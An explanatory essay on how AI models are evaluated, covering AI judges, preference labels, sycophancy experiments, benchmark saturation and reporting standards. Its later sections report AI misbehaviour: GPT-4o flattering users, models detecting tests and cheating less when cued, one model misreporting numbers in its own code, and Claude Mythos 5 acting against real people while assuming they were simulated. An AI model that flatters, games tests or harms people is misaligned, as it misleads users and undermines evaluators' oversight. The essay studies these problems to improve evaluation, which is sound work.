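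This is a position paper based on selected earlier work, so it shows that each assumption can fail but not how often. The best judges have also become harder to mislead since then. But better models won't solve the problem with SummEval, because it comes from how researchers define and collect the ratings.

A judge model's choices can also match people's while depending on partly different features of the answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers in which 102 researchers had chosen the winners. It estimated the effect of each feature while controlling for others, such as length. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. For four open-weight judges, the effect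 of variety was much larger, at 5.2 to 7.5 points. Two of these judges also strongly preferred longer answers, which the human voters did not.

### When an imperfect measure is good enough

An imperfect measure can still guide a decision if its purpose is clear. Chehbouni and colleagues treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. An AlpacaEval win rate is decent evidence for choosing between two versions of a writing assistant, where a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse, but it is very weak evidence that either version gives safe advice about antidepressants.

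A claim about helpfulness has to be specific enough for someone to check. Arena votes can support the claim that "English-speaking volunteers prefer this model's answers to everyday questions 55% of the time," but "this model is more helpful" is too vague to check. Expert rubrics have a similar advantage, because the experts write down what counts as a good response before anyone sees a score.

*EigenBench* (2025) applies this approach to a model's values. A developer or user supplies a constitution (a written statement of values), and a group of models judge how well one another's behaviour fits it. Each constitution produces its own ranking. The method gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. It assumes that a model that follows the constitution is better at recognizing whether others do. That assumption may be false, since a model could avoid flattery and still fail to notice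 it in another model's answer.

Stating a purpose doesn't prevent misuse either, since a developer can still train on a measure that was meant only for comparing finished models.

### What a majority vote discards

When several people label the same pair of answers, researchers usually combine their labels into one by majority vote. If 13 of 25 people prefer answer A, the recorded label is the same as if all 25 did.

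Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, and an 80% preference to a difference of 1.39. Training a reward model on only the majority label removes this distinction and pushes the model towards a confident preference in both cases.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing every annotator's label. It compares this with courts, which issue a binding majority decision but also record the dissents. The HelpSteer2 dataset at first included only the mean score from five annotators, but a later update added their individual scores.

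Disagreement matters less when the goal is to rank a few models. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators judged the same answers, with two people from each group on every item. In the expert group, the two annotators on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The groups' majority verdicts differed on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on how the researchers handled ties. Yet both groups produced the same ranking of models. A short ranking can therefore hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers, which matters for training because training uses labels for individual answers.

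Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended requests that have many good answers. They collected 31,250 human labels, 25 for each item, and measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who chose each option. With two options, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 20–5 split has 0.72, and a 13–12 split has almost 1. Chatbots, reward models and AI judges all matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. AI labels are therefore least reliable for requests where people disagree and it makes little sense to pick a single best answer.

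Some disagreement comes from carelessness or vague instructions. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help identify it, because a real difference in values should be fairly stable.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. One was balanced, and the last was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the values in those answers.

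People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models were much more alike. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The comparison isn't quite even, because people chose from answers that the researchers had selected to differ, while the models could write anything. GPT-4o was also only 80% to 91% accurate on answers whose values were known.

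Preference labels can record less when the candidate answers are similar. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every candidate is secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised that share to 60%.

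Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the labels come with written reasons, which should help other researchers separate differences in values from mistakes.

### Judging in low-resource languages

AI judges are least dependable in languages with little training data, where qualified human annotators are also hardest to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges across several languages or in low-resource ones. GPT models were judges in 26 of the papers and the only judges in 10.

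Twenty-three of the papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but often not in the language that most needed checking. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human judgments only in English. Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

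Where researchers did test judges in these languages, the results were poor. One study cited in the review measured consistency across 25 languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, and found an average of about 0.3. Larger models and multilingual training didn't directly improve consistency. In another study, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when human opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

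The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. If the bias towards high scores persists, a chatbot will appear to work better in Yorùbá than it does. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

### The GPT-4o update

Training a model on what users like can make it worse, even when their preferences are measured accurately. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

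The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's own evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, and the company chose to trust the positive results. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

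In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted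 fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from harmful agreement and how much from useful criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

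In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one. Their average rating for real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, and they didn't spend less time with other people.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, the ordinary model, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, their final accuracy was 81.9%, 59.6%, 44.7% and 8.7%, in that order. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with them, the accuracy-first version received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than each of the others, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.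 Ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary model and the two sycophantic versions.

The accuracy test and the policy discussions were separate, so this doesn't mean that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. In another experiment, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. However, an AI judge graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

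The strongest evidence against a general fear of sycophancy comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave about 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more supportive.

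The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but didn't reverse it, and users found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

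Together, the experiments suggest that people prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one but don't want much more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a majority preferred the sycophantic chatbot. That result can fit this pattern, because the study's neutral version avoided agreeing or disagreeing and may have been less supportive than an ordinary chatbot.

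Sycophancy's effect on decisions probably depends on the subject. When a user asks about an investment, a chatbot can supply facts that outweigh its flattery. In a personal conflict, it usually has only the user's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

### What would settle the open questions

A preference label covers one answer or one chat, but people return to chatbots for months. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. Researchers don't yet know whether the answers people prefer today leave them better off after fifty conversations. A developer could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to more and less agreeable versions of a chatbot for a year and tracking outcomes outside the chat, such as whether conflicts ended, whether people regretted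 their decisions and whether they continued necessary medical treatment. If the higher-rated version did at least as well on these outcomes, short-term approval would be a reasonable proxy for benefit.

**Work the user can't check.** Someone who asks for a legal memo or a large program often can't tell whether it is correct. The quantity to measure is

P(user accepts the work | it is correct) − P(user accepts the work | it is wrong)

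If users accept 90% of correct legal memos and 80% of wrong ones, training a model on their approval only weakly rewards getting the law right. Researchers could estimate the gap between these rates by giving users a mixture of sound work and work with errors that experts have already identified. For software, they could also record which accepted programs fail over the following months.

Preference labels usually come from users, but a model's responses also affect other people. Nobody would ask the sister to rate the message about antidepressants, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask the other people in the conflicts they studied for their ratings. Researchers could train one model on majority preferences and others on the preferences of particular groups, then compare the outcomes for each group and for the people affected by users' decisions. The comparison would show who gains and who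 loses, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a small gain for many people against a serious loss for a few.

Personalization would avoid some of these conflicts. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. A religious user and a secular user could receive different condolences without harm to anyone. But personalization could also give flattery to anyone who wants it, so developers would still have to decide which preferences to refuse.

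## Is evaluation falling behind model development?

Evaluation is partly falling behind model development. New benchmarks often stop separating the best models within a year or two, and outside researchers reproduce very few published scores. Judges have kept up better on questions that have a correct answer. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, but the evidence conflicts on whether this makes them look better or worse.

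The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report also concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Its evidence dates from before December 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries.

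This gap is in how well benchmarks predict real-world performance, which their age does not determine. "Falling behind" suggests a delay, so it is more useful to ask separately how long benchmarks last, whether judges are weaker than the models they grade, whether models behave differently under test, and whether evaluators have enough money and staff.

### How long benchmarks last

Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The revision is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

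A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart, which can happen well below 100%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a small difference for such a large gap in age. The study may have missed older benchmarks that saturated early and dropped out of use, but many new ones become highly saturated within two years.

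According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, saturation in these benchmarks depended mainly on their age and number of questions. Keeping the questions private did not reliably protect against saturation.

The number of questions matters because it limits how small a difference a test can detect. If two models each answer a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

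1.96 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

When two models are each about 90% accurate, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is 8.3 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.9 with 2,000. These figures assume that the models' mistakes are independent, and the margin is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions. Even so, a short test can stop distinguishing between models that still differ in accuracy.

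Judge errors can also make progress seem to level off. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If a model's true score rises from 90% to 98%, its measured score rises only from 87.5% to 93.5%, and a perfect model would get 95%. Faulty questions have the same effect. In early 2026 OpenAI advised against using SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to compare leading models, because many of its problems were flawed and models had increasingly seen the material in training.

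Saturation can also mean that a test has served its purpose. Tier 4 was meant to show whether AI could solve problems that were beyond nearly all models in 2025, and it has now shown that AI can. An old test can also still reveal when a model gets worse. IFEval, which dates from 2023, detected the large drop in instruction-following in four of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' six medical models.

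Evaluation becomes difficult when nobody can write a harder test to replace the old one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a proposal described in the February digest, addresses tasks so hard that people can't reliably write the questions or check long solutions. An answer passes unless someone can point to a specific mistake that others can verify. Early results suggest that this method can produce usable rankings on difficult mathematics. It would be less useful for advice, where people often disagree about whether something is a mistake.

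### Whether judges are weaker than the models they grade

When a company releases the most capable model available, every judge that outsiders can use may be weaker than that model. Dorner and colleagues' theorem then limits how many human labels the judge can save. The company itself may be able to grade the model with a stronger one that it hasn't released.

But judges are language models too, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct. The limit can also be higher for tasks that are easier to check than to do.

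Agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench hasn't improved in the same way, probably because the votes conflict with each other. Better models will therefore help most with grading code, mathematics and facts, but little with deciding which of two sound pieces of advice is better.

### Whether models behave differently under test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

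A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic looked for signs that this suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's choices. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post's main objection is that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. A model that became more careful could get the same score as one that became more reckless.

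A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how models' behaviour changed when they were told they were being evaluated. The models worked on a programming task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." This line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a benchmark's wording gives a similar cue, Fable 5.2 could cheat about a fifth as often on it as it would without the cue.

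The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. It also gives an example of an AI grader being useful. The grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the author at first suspected a bug because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

OpenAI researchers found a difference in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied AI agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. They compared test results with similar decisions in real use:

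gap = success rate in the test − success rate in comparable real use

The gap was negative for all six models, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in practice. It was largest for the models that most often misstated a test's purpose.

Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and true and false descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions.

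This may explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line mentioned a benchmark and also revealed that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 is consistent with this, since the model kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. If this is right, hiding what a test measures matters more than removing every sign of a test. Hiding what a published benchmark measures is difficult, because later models may be trained on text about it.

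Evaluators also have to decide how to treat bad behaviour by a model that seems to think it is in a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people unconnected to its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that such people were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

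No fixed test can establish how a model behaves outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is probably the most informative check, but it requires the developer's records of what customers' agents did, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

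### Whether money and staff keep up

The evidence on resources is mostly indirect. One sign of a shortage is that few groups check each other's results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or a sampling setting.

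When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences come from legitimate setup choices, and researchers may be more likely to repeat results that look doubtful. But without the settings, a reader often can't tell why two scores differ.

AI judges make it easy to run more tests, so the shortage of evaluation is worst where people have to do the grading. For GDPval, OpenAI collected 1,980 expert comparisons per model. If each took as long as an expert's first review of a task, the comparisons would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A large company can divide this work among many experts, but few outside groups could repeat it for every new model.

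The number of public evaluators has grown. By mid-2026, governments in 11 jurisdictions had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

But these bodies have limited capacity. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident while several teams worked on security. AISI resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question what evaluators should prioritize when money, people and time are limited.

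Companies can also decline to take part. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but a public evaluator can't guarantee a continuous record if it can only test the models companies invite it to test.

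### Better statistics

Evaluators can also learn more from the tests they already run. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

AI 800-3, a statistical guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two meanings of accuracy. One is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark. The other, generalized accuracy, is how well it would do on the larger pool of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. The trade publication ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations.

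Suppose a model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, and repeating the test gives no new information. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, its accuracy on the pool is still uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model for this. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

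The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider range, which lets the evaluator estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions. In tests with 22 leading models and three benchmarks, NIST found that it gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy and measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. It also identifies unusually hard questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

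This is progress in statistical method, but it doesn't correct a biased judge. If a judge passes every answer that contains invented citations, the statistical model will count those answers as correct and precisely estimate the wrong quantity.

### New guidance and reporting standards

Several other projects deal with how evaluators choose, run and report tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide that CAISI opened for comment until 31 March 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, added detailed advice for outside evaluators in July 2026.

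The network's ten members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting forms for anyone who uses an AI judge.

None of these documents binds anyone, and the OECD article gives its authors' views, not the organization's. They differ in how much they would reduce dependence on a single judge:

| Work | What evaluators should do | Effect on dependence on one judge |
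|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, NIST | Define the objective, choose a benchmark that fits it, and make the evaluation reproducible | Indirect: good records make it easier to rerun a test with another judge |
| AI 800-3, NIST | Model the uncertainty in scores | None |
| Guide for outside evaluators, international network | Check the judge against people and keep its verdicts | Direct, though using a second judge is optional |
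| Five-step roadmap | Test throughout a system's life, across languages and settings, with qualified examiners | None directly |
| LLJ Cards, Chehbouni and colleagues | Answer 45 questions about the judge and its purpose | Reveals the dependence and asks for an open alternative |

The network's most useful advice is to compare the judge with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and prediction-powered inference. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the human sample is likely to help more than extra judges. Evaluators should also save the judge's logs and record the exact model version, provider and settings, which would make it easier to study a later change of judge.

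Some of the advice would make results less precise. The network recommends adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%, so that evaluators don't tune a test to its own questions. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that would leave about 200 for the final result, and the margin of error on a 50% win rate would grow from about 3.5 percentage points to 7. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a smaller tuning set would often be enough.

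The guide also leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, and tests of how a model tends to behave, where awareness of being tested matters most. It does tell evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, and warns that a model that expresses none may still be aware.

Princeton researchers criticized the scope of NIST's draft in *NIST benchmark reliability*, arguing that reliability should be a separate objective from accuracy. A model that always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly has the same average accuracy as one with an 80% chance of answering each correctly, but only the first lets users learn when to trust it.

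NIST is also building its own tests. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) describes one of these, the AITE programme, which runs models on data their developers haven't seen. Participation is voluntary and the first phase has few datasets, so NIST warns against reading too much into early results. A separate NIST framework, TEVV-Athlon (NIST, 2026), aims to assess the effects of AI systems in real use, which bears more directly on the evaluation gap.

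The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets stronger obligations. According to the network's guide, companies that sign it must show that their evaluations are sound in themselves, that the results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. However, signing is voluntary, and these requirements don't specify which judge to use.

LLJ Cards deal with the judge most directly. On each card, researchers state whether the judge is proprietary, which version they used and when, and whether they offer an open-source alternative. They also explain how they tested its validity and reliability, what their criteria miss, and whether anyone should try to measure the quality at all. Researchers could complete the card and still rely entirely on GPT-4.1, but readers would know that before trusting the result.

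The main obstacle is getting researchers to fill in the forms. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier checklists never became widespread, partly because they duplicate work. Their Evaluation Cards collect details automatically from existing records and show where information is missing or only one party has reported a score. But software can't recover a judge's prompt or version that nobody published, so journals and conferences would probably have to require at least those details.
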